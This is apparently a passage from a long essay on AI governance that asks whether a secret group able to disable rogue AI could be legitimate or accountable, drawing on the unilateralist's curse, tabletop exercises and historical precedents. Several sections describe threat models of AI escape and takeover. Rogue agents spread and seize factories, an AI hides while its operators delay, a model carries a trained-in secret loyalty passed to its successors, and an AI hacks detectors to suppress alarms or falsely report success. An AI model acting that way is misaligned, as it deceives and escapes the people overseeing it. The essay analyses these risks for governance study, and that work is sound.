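Doctors use the same rule. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that they may treat a patient for malaria when it is not very probable, because the disease can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy. If a treatment's benefit is nine times its harm, the threshold for treating is a 10% probability of disease. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 41 people, nearly all practising doctors, and found that fewer chose to treat as the benefit shrank relative to the harm. The model that best matched their choices combined calculation with intuition and regret.

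The rule gives strange results when one possible outcome is human extinction. Suppose a group believes that stopping a rogue AI would save eight billion people, and that attacking a harmless system by mistake would kill a million. The threshold is then about one in 8,000. In the detector example, one suspicious case in 1,000 is real, so under the rule the group should attack every suspicious case without using the detector. If a mistake would kill only 10,000 people, the threshold is about one in 800,000. The group should then attack even when the detector finds nothing, because the chance that the emergency is real is still about one in 99,000.

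The problem is partly that the group has exaggerated *B*. It should count only the lives that its own action would save, given that the attack might fail or someone else might have stopped the AI anyway. If there is a 1% chance that the attack makes the difference, *B* falls to 80 million lives and the threshold rises to just over 1%. *C* is also much larger if another country might mistake the attack for an act of war. Even so, a threshold of 1% is well below 9%, so the group would still act on its first alarm.

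The rule is sound if the probabilities are right, and demanding near certainty before preventing extinction would be foolish. But doctors can estimate their probabilities from thousands of earlier patients, while nobody can tell a one-in-8,000 chance of an AI catastrophe from a one-in-a-million chance, so the decision depends on who is guessing. If several groups can act, the most frightened one will, which is the unilateralist's curse again.

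### Whom to blame

Even people who agree that there is an emergency may not know what kind it is. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants played senior American officials advising the president. Each two-hour session had two rounds. In the first, a huge cyberattack hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second, set a week later, participants learned that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled, and that they were spreading around the world and taking over factories.

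RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in the spring of 2025, with 50 places filled in all. Current or former government officials filled 17 of them and analysts the rest. In the first round, the response that participants wanted depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Relations with China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Confrontation |
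| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | China would ideally join |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks at once to stop it spreading | Rapid cooperation |

Participants thought these responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. They also favoured more aggressive action because they were uncertain about further attacks. They did find some steps that would be useful no matter who was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots.

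In two of the sessions, participants disagreed about whether ordinary citizens should help by destroying machines that might be dangerous. Some saw this as civil defence, while others objected that vigilantes might wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. A counter-AI group with better tools could make the same mistake on a larger scale. If it attacked Chinese machines during the first round, the Chinese government might well blame Washington.

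The exercise shows what a few dozen informed people worried about in an invented crisis, not how often they would have been right. Still, Hugging Face faced the same problem in July 2026. Participants in the exercise were supposed to have the whole American intelligence system behind them, and a small group would have much less information.

### Institutions that do not act

Supporters of a counter-AI group can reply that official bodies may recognise a real danger and still do nothing. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* gives several reasons to expect this from the people in charge of an AI. A shutdown would hurt shareholders, staff and customers, who would all know whom to blame, while the benefit would be avoiding a disaster that nobody could be sure would have happened. Similarly, if NASA had postponed the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, there would have been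 no explosion to prove the decision right.

People also put off disruptive decisions in the hope of better news. In 2022 NASA left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad as a storm approached, because moving it indoors would have caused a long delay. By the time the forecast clearly showed a hurricane, it was too late to move the rocket. An AI's operators might likewise ask for another day of investigation, and the AI could use that day to hide.

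Once they decide, they may find the shutdown harder than they expected. The essay describes a hypothetical attempt by OpenAI to switch off GPT-4, a model from 2023. OpenAI's engineers would have had to stop several public services, find experimental copies that perhaps nobody had listed, and persuade Microsoft to stop the versions it ran. Microsoft had trouble keeping even a simple chatbot offline. In 2016 it took down Tay after users taught it to post offensive messages, then accidentally put it back online a week later during testing.

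The essay's main example is the OpenAI board, which dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023 and then had to take him back under pressure from staff and investors. One reader argued instead that the board lost support because it never gave a convincing reason. On that view, people would accept a shutdown if they could see the evidence for it, but a secret group would find it hard to show them that evidence.

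Governments can be just as hesitant. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a crisis exercise with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model for cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed the company that made it. Acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. The officials had no agreed thresholds for calling something a crisis, so they debated what they were facing during time they could have spent responding.

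This is the best argument for letting someone outside the company decide. A small group with no shareholders or customers would avoid some of these pressures, but people who had spent years preparing to fight a rogue AI would want their work to have been worthwhile, and might be too ready to see one. The essay recommends a public body protected from outside pressure, like the range safety officer who uses criteria set before launch to decide whether to destroy a rocket that has gone off course. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the decision to a cabinet secretary, who is outside the company but still subject to political pressure.

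Supporters also point out that people who defied the majority have often been right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that unilateral action may have done more good than harm in the past, perhaps because people were usually too obedient. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret American documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them.

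These examples give only limited support to the case for a secret strike force. Ellsberg gave the public evidence it could examine, and other doctors could test Semmelweis's advice. The essay also lists Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. Petrov acted on his own judgement, but he used it to dismiss an alarm.

### Remedies that secrecy rules out

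Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the curse. They suggest several ways to follow it, and a secret group could use only some of them:

| Remedy | Could a secret group use it? |
|---|---|
| Share evidence and reasoning with the others who could act | No, because it would have to reveal itself |
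| Hold a majority vote among them and accept the result | No, for the same reason |
| Let one agreed party decide for everyone | No, unless the groups know about each other |
| Obey existing laws and institutions | Yes, but it would have to give up unauthorised action |
| Demand stronger evidence before acting | Yes, if it can estimate how many others could act |
| Act only if most of the others would probably approve | Yes, but it would have to guess their views |

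Requiring stronger evidence before acting can prevent many harmful actions while blocking few useful ones. In one version of the model, four parties get the best results if each acts only when it estimates the action's value to be above 1, instead of above zero. This lowers the chance that someone takes an action worth −1 from about 50% to 9%, while the chance that someone takes an action worth +1 is still 94%. The parties don't need to communicate, but each needs a rough idea of how many others there are, and all of them have to follow the rule.

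Guessing how others would vote is less reliable, because members who mostly talk to each other are likely to overestimate how many people agree with them. According to the paper, this rule would still help a little if the keenest parties realise they are unusually keen.

They also raise a problem with asking only those who are able to act. Some people could have built the means to act but didn't because they thought it was a bad idea, so a vote that leaves them out favours action. A vote among the owners of hacking tools for disabling AI would have this bias. The authors suggest that perhaps everyone the action affects should have a vote, which here would include the people whose computers the group meant to enter.

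## Could the holders of such power be held to account?

Once institutions depend on AI, a group that can disable any AI system can also disable its rivals, because a tool that stops a rogue model will usually stop an obedient one too. If an army uses AI to fly its drones, plan its supply routes and sort its intelligence, the group could disable that army. It could do the same to a bank, a ministry or another AI company.

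That power would grow as other people handed more work over to AI, even if the group did nothing. A government that could no longer run its air defences or pay pensions without AI would have to take the group's wishes seriously, and the group might never need to do more than hint. The group could also favour a friendly country by shutting down every military AI except that country's, leaving it the only country with working AI forces.

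The group would also decide which systems were rogue. An outsider often can't tell whether an AI is acting against its users' wishes or carrying them out. A government with the tools to stop rogue AI might call an opposition party's campaign software out of control shortly before an election.

People accept that police and armies have dangerous powers partly because both must explain what they do to someone who can overrule, punish or remove them. It would be hard to hold a group to account in this way if it could switch off the systems its overseers relied on.

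### How AI could help a few people seize power

Seizing a state illegally has normally required help from many people, some of whom might refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent troops into Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought in 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could remove this protection. They worried mainly about heads of state, military leaders and the heads of AI companies, but their argument also applies to a counter-AI group.

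Soldiers and officials can refuse orders they believe are wrong or illegal. If robots and AI agents do their work instead, and the makers have built them to obey one leader, nobody is left to refuse. A counter-AI group made up of people keeps some of this protection. If thirty engineers run its tools, any of them can decline an order, warn the target or go to the press. But a group that wants to keep up with a fast-moving AI has good reason to let its own AI agents do the work, and its leader would then need the agreement of very few people.

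Supporters could use the same argument in favour of such groups. If a president staged a coup with robot soldiers, a group able to disable the robots might save the constitution. This benefit gives democracies a reason to have such means outside the president's control. But the same tools could disable the forces defending parliament, so the plotters would try to capture them first, and if they captured them from a secret group, the public might never know.

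An AI might also have a *secret loyalty*, meaning it serves one person's interests while appearing to serve its official users. Someone with enough access to the training could train this loyalty into the model, which would behave normally until it had a chance to act. Testers would have to guess what would trigger it. AI increasingly helps build later AI, so a disloyal model could pass the loyalty on to its successors. One person might control all of these models by the time armies and ministries were using them.

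A hunter AI would be a good place to hide a secret loyalty, because its makers would already have trained it to break into other people's computers and avoid removal. The members of a secret group might believe that they commanded it together when it obeyed only the member who had supervised its training. They would have no outside auditor to detect this. This could also happen in a state laboratory, but an inspector from another institution could at least examine the training records there.

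Davidson and his co-authors also worry that only a few people could have access to the strongest AI. If AI automated AI research, one project might pull far ahead, and its leaders could put huge numbers of AI copies to work on strategy, hacking or new weapons. Everyone else would have only weaker models to defend themselves with. A counter-AI group needs this kind of advantage, since its tools work only if other people can't block them. A group that saved flaws for an emergency would try to keep its advantage for as long as it could, whereas the partners in Project Glasswing gave up some of theirs with each flaw they repaired.

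People who tried to seize power like this would have to trust the AI that did it for them. They couldn't easily ask other people to check on it, because those people might refuse or reveal the plan. An AI with aims of its own could take advantage of the lack of oversight, so a group founded to prevent an AI takeover might make one easier.

Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, and the full argument assumes AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials with little supervision. A group that relied on hacking would need AI to do much less. No human attacker took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, so AI may replace reluctant hackers well before it replaces reluctant soldiers.

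*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends several safeguards. Developers should write rules against helping with coups into their models' specifications and their government contracts, and have independent teams test whether the models follow these rules. They should audit models for secret loyalties and protect them against tampering, including by the company's senior executives. Several independent parties should have access to the strongest models and know how the developer is using its computing power. Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* also recommends against a single central AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

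A public defence body could adopt nearly all of these safeguards. It could have outsiders inspect its hunter AI, buy its tools from competing suppliers and divide command of them. A secret group could also divide command among its members, but it couldn't admit independent auditors and stay secret.

### Tests of legitimacy

Even a group that would never attempt a coup needs a right to use its power over other people, and skill does not give it that right. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether a superintelligent AI could ever have a legitimate role in government, and draws on tests that scholars developed for human institutions. One of these scholars, the philosopher David Estlund, warns against the "expert/boss fallacy", the assumption that whoever knows best is entitled to give orders. AI researchers may understand a rogue model better than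 any judge, and the judge should listen to them, but their knowledge does not entitle them to break into a hospital's computers.

Mattias Kumm, a legal scholar, has proposed four principles for authority beyond the state. Such an authority should act under law, leave to smaller bodies what they can handle, let the people affected take part and hold it accountable, and protect fundamental rights. Mark Bovens, who studies public administration, divides accountability into transparency about an institution's actions, a duty to justify them to someone, and the possibility of sanctions.

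The philosopher Philip Pettit has a stricter test. He considers people unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could become cruel at any time. A counter-AI group that nobody can control fails this test as soon as it acquires its tools, even if its members are good people who never use them.

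The philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority is more favorable to such a group. In his view, an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. They need not understand its reasoning as long as they can judge its record. A team of skilled defenders might earn such authority through years of good decisions. But large AI emergencies are rare, so any record would be short, and nobody outside a secret group could examine it.

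The table applies these tests to four possible holders of the power to disable other people's AI:

| Test | Secret society | AI company | State agency | Treaty body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legality: does the law allow it to act? | No, breaking into other people's computers is a crime in most countries | Yes on its own systems, rarely on anyone else's | Yes at home, if a statute says so | Yes among its members, but states outside the treaty have not agreed |
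| Participation: do the people affected have a say? | No | Very little, unless they own shares or are large customers | Voters do, foreigners do not | Only through their governments |
| Accountability: can anyone demand reasons and impose a penalty? | Only other members | Its board, regulators and courts | Legislators and courts, if they can see the evidence | Member governments, though powerful ones may escape penalties |
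| Protection of rights: can a victim appeal or get compensation? | No | Through contracts and ordinary courts | Yes, if the law provides for it | Only if the treaty creates a tribunal or national courts help |
| Freedom from arbitrary power: can others stop misuse? | No | Partly, if customers have other suppliers and regulators are strong | Partly, if several institutions share control | Partly, if no member can act alone |

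The entries for the state agency assume that legislators know it exists. A hidden unit inside a government is much more like the secret society, as Italians found in 1990 when they learned of Gladio, a secret Cold War network.

A treaty body guards well against arbitrary power but is further from ordinary citizens. The European Union has had a similar problem. Its national parliaments can object that a proposed law deals with something their own countries should handle. In 2012 twelve parliaments objected in this way to a draft law on the right to strike, and Rost notes that the European Commission withdrew it. But the Commission was free to keep the proposal, and said it withdrew the draft because governments didn't support it. Members of an AI treaty who wanted real protection against misuse would need the right to block an action as well as object to it.

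Kumm's principle about smaller bodies also affects the order in which organizations should act. Developers and hosting companies should act first, on their own machines. If they refuse or fail, a national agency should step in. An international body should step in when the problem crosses borders and national agencies can't deal with it.

Central banks show that experts can hold great power at some distance from politicians and still be held to account. They publish minutes and testify to legislators, and governments can replace their leaders. According to Rost, these checks work independently, so a bank that explains itself badly still has to testify and can still lose its governor. Secrecy would defeat all these checks at once, because nobody can question or dismiss people they don't know about.

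A very capable AI could make even an agency that isn't secret hard to hold to account. If no overseer could follow the reasoning of the agency's hunter AI, legislators couldn't judge the agency's explanations or decide whether anyone deserved punishment. Wisconsin's Supreme Court dealt with a simpler case in 2016, when it let judges consult a program that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. The maker kept the program's workings secret, so the court required warnings about its limits and did not let it determine a sentence. Similarly, a hunter AI might identify a suspicious system and let an official decide whether to order action against it, though the official could have little time to decide during a fast-moving attack.

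Most of the work these tests require takes place before or after an emergency, so they may be less of an obstacle than they seem when a rogue AI could kill everyone. A law passed in advance and an inquiry held afterwards take no time away from the people trying to stop it. Rost treats failure on any one test as enough to reject a proposal, yet concedes that real institutions don't satisfy all of them perfectly.

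### How fear of one holder created others

OpenAI began partly as an attempt to stop one company from controlling advanced AI. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. According to the collection *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman then proposed, and Musk agreed to, a foundation with five self-appointed governors: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other wealthy technology entrepreneurs. They would use the technology "for the good of the world", and would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious.

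OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a non-profit, without that board. Two months later Musk wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In April 2016 he said he and his colleagues had created OpenAI to keep the power of AI widely distributed.

By 2017 OpenAI's founders were worried about one another. They had realised they would need billions of dollars for computing and were negotiating over a for-profit company. In emails published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), Musk wrote that he would have clear control of the company at the start, "but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 people, which would leave him with about a quarter of the influence. But he also wanted the right to appoint four members,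 and a rule that all but one of the existing members must agree to each new member. Two of his appointees could therefore have stopped the board from growing.

Musk's co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman replied that absolute control was plainly very important to him, whatever he intended now. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create one, but they thought it foolish to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. Pettit would object to such a company for the same reason.

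Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed because they thought the company would matter much more than any individual once it was close to AGI. AI that can replace its makers would weaken the threat to resign even further.

The same email questioned why Altman wanted to be chief executive and how AGI fitted his political goals. Musk ended the discussions that day, left in February 2018 and started a competing company, xAI, in 2023. Altman became chief executive. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that he outlasted the board that dismissed him in 2023. OpenAI's founders had worried about control from the beginning, but the board, which had formal authority to remove the chief executive, could not make his dismissal last.

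Other OpenAI staff had already left to found Anthropic. Musk said in July 2026 that they had lost trust in Altman's leadership, and admitted that his own attempt to counter Google had instead sped up the AI race, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026).

OpenAI chose which emails to publish while Musk was suing it, and Musk was speaking as the owner of a competitor. A jury found in May 2026 that he had brought his claims too late, so the case did not settle who was right in 2017. Money and ambition were also motives, and Google would probably have faced serious competition anyway. Still, the founders wrote privately at the time that they wanted to stop one person or company from controlling AGI. That fear was one reason the field gained another competitor, and later one reason the founders split.

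If a group could disable any AI, governments and companies that learned of it would want similar tools, if only to protect themselves. A team of hackers could build them for far less than the billions of dollars OpenAI needed to compete with Google. Each new group would also worsen the unilateralist's curse, the risk that one of many groups able to act alone will do so on a mistaken judgment.

### Spreading the defence among many holders

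Distrust between rivals can also be useful. In the July interview, Musk suggested giving the leading AI companies a week or two to examine each other's models before release, because a competitor has good reason to report faults. Other writers have proposed systems of defence in which many parties watch one another.

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann criticise the search for a perfectly benevolent AI to take charge of the world. They compare it to the old question "Who should rule?", which political philosophers asked until some questioned whether there must be a single ruler. Civilisation already contains companies and states far more capable than any individual, and it survives partly because these have different aims and none can dominate. They argue that anyone who can control what the first very powerful AI does should use that ability to create many AIs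 that check each other.

One proposed defence consists of automatic watchers that also watch one another and act against any that malfunction. Anyone could inspect the design, and all the participating countries would switch the system on at the same moment, so nobody would have to trust a single institution. The watchers would show people what they saw only if it met criteria that everyone had agreed beforehand.

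William Binney tried something similar at the NSA before September 2001. His surveillance program, ThinThread, encrypted data about individuals and revealed it only if a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The agency cancelled ThinThread and later used a similar system without these protections. The NSA could make that decision alone, which a system with many owners is meant to prevent.

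Peterson and colleagues also want much safer computers, because a network of watchers is no use if an attacker can take it over. They say engineers have known most of the necessary methods since the 1960s and 1970s, such as giving each program access only to what it needs for its task. But the world has spent trillions of dollars on software built in other ways, so they would introduce secure systems alongside the old ones and gradually replace the old ones. Better security needs no central authority with a weapon, since every owner who installs it keeps out both rogue AIs and over-eager defenders.

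The paper admits a serious problem with the watchers. One country might finish its part early and strike before the others were ready, and even peaceful countries might strike first for fear of this. The paper says, "We see no simple answer to this challenge." Once running, the proposed system would also have an effective monopoly of force. Many parties would own it, but a country that wanted to leave would still have to face it.

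Andrew Critch's pivotal process, in which participants jointly build an "immune system", would also make abuse harder, because each participant would answer to its own courts or voters. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch asked readers to assume for the sake of argument that such a system would be enough to make the world safe. The essay mainly compares ways to build one, so it is better evidence that sharing the work reduces fear than that the finished system would stop a rogue AI.

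Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to favour technologies that help people defend themselves over those that help them do harm. He calls this "d/acc", short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) worries that superintelligent AI might destroy humanity, and that it might permanently take away people's power. A central authority strong enough to prevent humanity's destruction could help bring about that permanent loss of power.

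Buterin also proposes a last resort that nobody could easily use against a rival. Large AI machines would run only while they received weekly signatures from three international bodies. Each signature would cover all of these machines worldwide, so nobody could stop one country's computers and leave another's running. He thinks withholding the signatures could remove at least 90% of the world's available computing power for a year or two. Chip licences that an authority grants one by one are more precise but easier to abuse. A worldwide pause would be far too crude for an ordinary incident, and it would still do most harm to the countries that relied most on AI.

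### Whether a dispersed defence would be fast and strong enough

A network that needs every member's agreement may act too late. But its members can divide control without giving everyone a veto. Suppose that five institutions each hold part of a digital key, and any three of them can use it. Each has a 90% chance of responding in time to a real emergency. The chance that at least three respond is

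10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 99%.

Suppose also that each has a 10% chance of agreeing to misuse the key. The chance that at least three do is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

One institution acting alone would respond in time to 90% of real emergencies and misuse the key 10% of the time, so dividing control improves both figures. Requiring all five to agree would make misuse extremely unlikely, but all five would respond in time to only 59% of real emergencies.

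The calculation assumes that the institutions act independently. If one government can put pressure on three of them, or if they all run the same faulty software, dividing the key gives much less protection. The institutions would also need time to contact each other, and a rogue AI might attack their communications. A divided key works best for chips or for a hunter AI on guarded machines. It gives little protection for hacking tools, because anyone who has used them may have kept a copy.

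Detectors of rogue AI may be harder to protect than the cut-off devices. Readers of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* discussed how a rogue AI could defeat Critch's network. A detector has to process data from unsafe machines and accept regular updates, so a capable AI could probably hack it. The AI might then suppress the alarm, or falsely report that the cut-off devices had worked. One reader with hardware experience replied that simple devices can be extremely hard to hack if they run fixed code and have very little outside contact. A dispersed defence could therefore combine many different detectors with simple cut-off devices.

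A dispersed defence may still be too weak. If one AI is far more capable than all the others, a hundred weaker ones may not restrain it, and every society may need some authority able to act quickly against an attacker. Nick Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis supports a strong central authority for similar reasons, and Bengio's network of laboratories was meant to be strong while dividing power among several holders. Dispersed defence works best if AI improves gradually and several parties have systems of similar strength, which is also when defenders least need a single group with extraordinary power.

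### Handing the power back

Supporters of a central group can reply that its power would be temporary, like that of a Roman dictator. Rome could appoint a dictator in a grave emergency, but he had to leave office within six months and was supposed to preserve the constitution. In the traditional account, Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC to deal with a military crisis, ended it in sixteen days and resigned at once.

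Rost explains that this could work because the dictator was only a little more capable than the people who had appointed him, lived among citizens who expected him to step down, and would suffer if he refused. The limits on dictators weakened when these conditions did. Julius Caesar, whose soldiers were loyal to him personally, became dictator for life in 44 BC. The political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino see a similar weakness in modern emergency powers, because the rules for granting them are stronger than the rules for taking them back.

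A counter-AI group with a powerful hunter AI would be more like Caesar, who held on to power, than Cincinnatus, who gave it up. The group could be far more capable than everyone else, and its AI would have no career or reputation to lose by staying loyal to it. A secret group would also have made no public promise that anyone could enforce. Musk's private assurance that his control of OpenAI would soon change would have been just as hard to enforce.

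A promise to give up power is more credible if the power ends automatically. A hunter AI could run on machines that stop after a few days unless an outside body renews their permission. The people who use the AI should have no part in the renewal, because they may keep finding reasons to continue. Each renewal could also require a larger majority than the last, as the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has suggested for emergency powers after terrorist attacks.

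The group also has to give up its tools in a way that others can check. Deleting software proves little, because someone may have another copy. But if the group reports the flaws that its hacking tools exploit, the owners of the affected systems can fix them, which makes every copy of the tools much less useful. An authority that controls chips could give its successor new keys and cancel the old ones. Outside inspectors could confirm that the group no longer has the computing power to run its hunter AI.

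Finally, someone must be able to force the group to keep its promise. Before the group received its tools, the army and the courts would need systems that it could not switch off. Otherwise, the group could disable the systems of anyone who tried to take away its power.

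## What earlier secret forces and volunteer defenders did

No counter-AI group has yet held power that someone would later have to take away, so the best available evidence comes from older projects that partly resemble such a group. These include schemes for scientists to guide humanity, secret armies kept in case of invasion, and attempts to stop malicious software on other people's computers.

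### Wells's conspiracy and Szilard's Bund

In *The Open Conspiracy* (1928), the English novelist H. G. Wells called on educated and influential people from nearly every occupation to bring about a world that was "politically, socially and economically unified", which he thought science had made possible. *Moonshine*, the first chapter of Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb, describes the plan as a public collusion of science-minded industrialists and financiers to set up a world republic. The plan was not secret, despite its name, so anyone could read it and argue against it, and it did not lead to a world republic.

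The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard borrowed Wells's term and went to see him in London in 1929. Szilard had his own plan for a ruling elite, which he called the Bund, German for "league". Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) describes his plan to pick gifted teenagers and train them to think independently about humanity's largest problems. They would live on very little money, and many would take a vow of celibacy. They would work in cells of a few dozen, take key positions in the main institutions and steer public opinion. Szilard wrote that the Bund was meant "to represent the state" rather than to resemble a political party. Its members would choose their own successors, so nobody outside could have removed them.

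Szilard never founded the Bund, but he kept trying to win scientists a say over nuclear weapons. In 1945 he urged James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, to let a group of scientists advise the cabinet directly. Byrnes disliked Szilard's wish to help make policy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, had Szilard watched and considered imprisoning him. Palladium attributes Szilard's failure partly to poor organisation, since he could get colleagues to sign petitions but had no other way to pressure officials. He did better after the war, when he campaigned publicly for civilian control of nuclear energy and Congress passed a law providing for it.

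Vannevar Bush, an engineer turned administrator, was much better at this. In 1940 he bypassed the usual channels to create a wartime research agency. Critics called it a grab for authority and money by a small group of scientists and engineers. Bush later agreed, but said no other way would have been fast enough. Still, he took his plan to the president, who approved it in under ten minutes, and Bush generally left decisions about using the weapons to politicians and generals. People who despair of institutions tend to overlook that a small group can sometimes get a lawful mandate quickly.

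### Keeping fission secret

Szilard also organised a real conspiracy, which failed in 1939 and succeeded in 1940. He had worried since 1933 that someone might build a bomb from a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases particles that split others. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. The historian Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work and found secrecy alien to science.

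In January 1939 Szilard learned that a uranium atom splits when a neutron hits it, a process called fission. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction would be possible. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on the same question. He said secrecy might become necessary and he would send a cable if anyone agreed on it. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

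By the end of March Szilard had much more support. Fermi had reluctantly agreed to accept a majority decision, and the *Physical Review* was holding back the Columbia papers. Two prominent British physicists and a laboratory in Washington promised to help. Niels Bohr joined in, although he doubted that anyone could keep such a secret. Under the plan, physicists would still send their papers to journals, to prove who made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the democracies would exchange copies privately.

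Joliot rejected the plan in early April. His team disliked secrecy on principle and needed to publish first to attract money for nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. In addition, an American news release had wrongly suggested that the Washington laboratory had already published the same discovery. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* also attributes the refusal to something already in print. On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission released three or four neutrons. Physicists in Britain and Germany then warned their governments, and both countries began official research.

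The 1939 plan was vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse because any one laboratory could end it by publishing. Szilard made this worse by writing to the French before he had a definite request.

The American government offered little help. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. By then Szilard had withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. Fermi, under protest, kept back his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists measured the absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon, and spent the war short of the rare material they used instead. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could make a new element that would undergo fission. This was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay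 publication by falsely implying that an official effort to withhold papers was under way.

Gregory Breit, a physicist on a committee of the National Research Council, wrote to journal editors on his own initiative and asked them to send papers on fission to his subcommittee before printing them. The subcommittee would circulate sensitive papers to a few researchers and publish them later with their original dates, so that the authors kept the credit. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement.

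The physicists' decision to withhold their results is the best precedent for a small group that acts before the authorities do. It worked in 1940 largely because France was falling to the German army and few physicists still needed persuading. Breit also had the backing of a respected institution, and nearly all important American physics papers went through a few editors. But the physicists withheld only their own results. They didn't enter anyone else's laboratory, and any author or editor could have refused to take part.

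### Gladio

After the Second World War, several Western European countries set up secret "stay-behind" networks to carry out sabotage and guerrilla warfare if the Soviet Union invaded. The Italian network was called Gladio, though people often use the name for all of them. Military Wiki, a volunteer-written site and a weak source, adds that the organisers mainly recruited hardline anti-communists, including former fascists.

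The invasion never came, but the networks lasted for about forty years. In 1990 an Italian magistrate investigating a neo-fascist attack discovered Gladio by chance, as Norton-Taylor (1990) reported in *The Guardian*. Prime Minister Giulio Andreotti then told the Italian parliament that the unit had once hidden weapons across the country. More than 600 people were still on its payroll, according to *CIA Organized Secret Army in Western Europe*, a press report from the time. Andreotti thought Italy should dismantle it.

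On 22 November the European Parliament condemned the networks in its *Resolution on the Gladio affair* (1990). Members complained that the organisation had "escaped all democratic controls" and that people in the highest offices often knew nothing about it, so they could not use their authority to stop it. Parliament asked governments to dismantle the networks and courts to investigate them, but the resolution could not force them to do so.

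Officials disagreed about who had been in charge. The Parliament blamed national secret services working with NATO, and protested that American officers at NATO had encouraged the networks. A NATO spokesman denied that the alliance had ever contemplated guerrilla war, and an American official called the Italian force "solely an Italian operation".

It is well established that the networks existed, had weapons and operated outside parliamentary control, but whether they took part in political violence in Europe is disputed. The Parliament cited judicial inquiries as evidence that military secret services in some member states, or uncontrolled branches of them, had been involved in serious terrorism and crime. It did not accuse the stay-behind networks of these crimes, and said only that it feared they might have interfered illegally in domestic politics. Gladio is therefore weak evidence that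 secret defenders turn to terrorism. It does provide good evidence that a secret force can outlast the reasons for creating it. Secrecy also harms innocent members, because they have no independent record to clear them.

### Welchia

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster spread around the world through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. Within days an unknown programmer released a second worm, Welchia, to undo the damage. It entered computers without their owners' permission, removed Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's fix for the flaw, and spread to other machines.

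Welchia did what its author seems to have intended on each computer, but when many machines in one organisation searched for others and downloaded the repair at the same time, the traffic could bring down the whole network. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* compared the worm to "an overly helpful relative who thinks he knows how to handle the plumbing". According to ITBusiness.ca's *Fear of a white hat*, the worm slowed computers at Air Canada and several other companies to a crawl.

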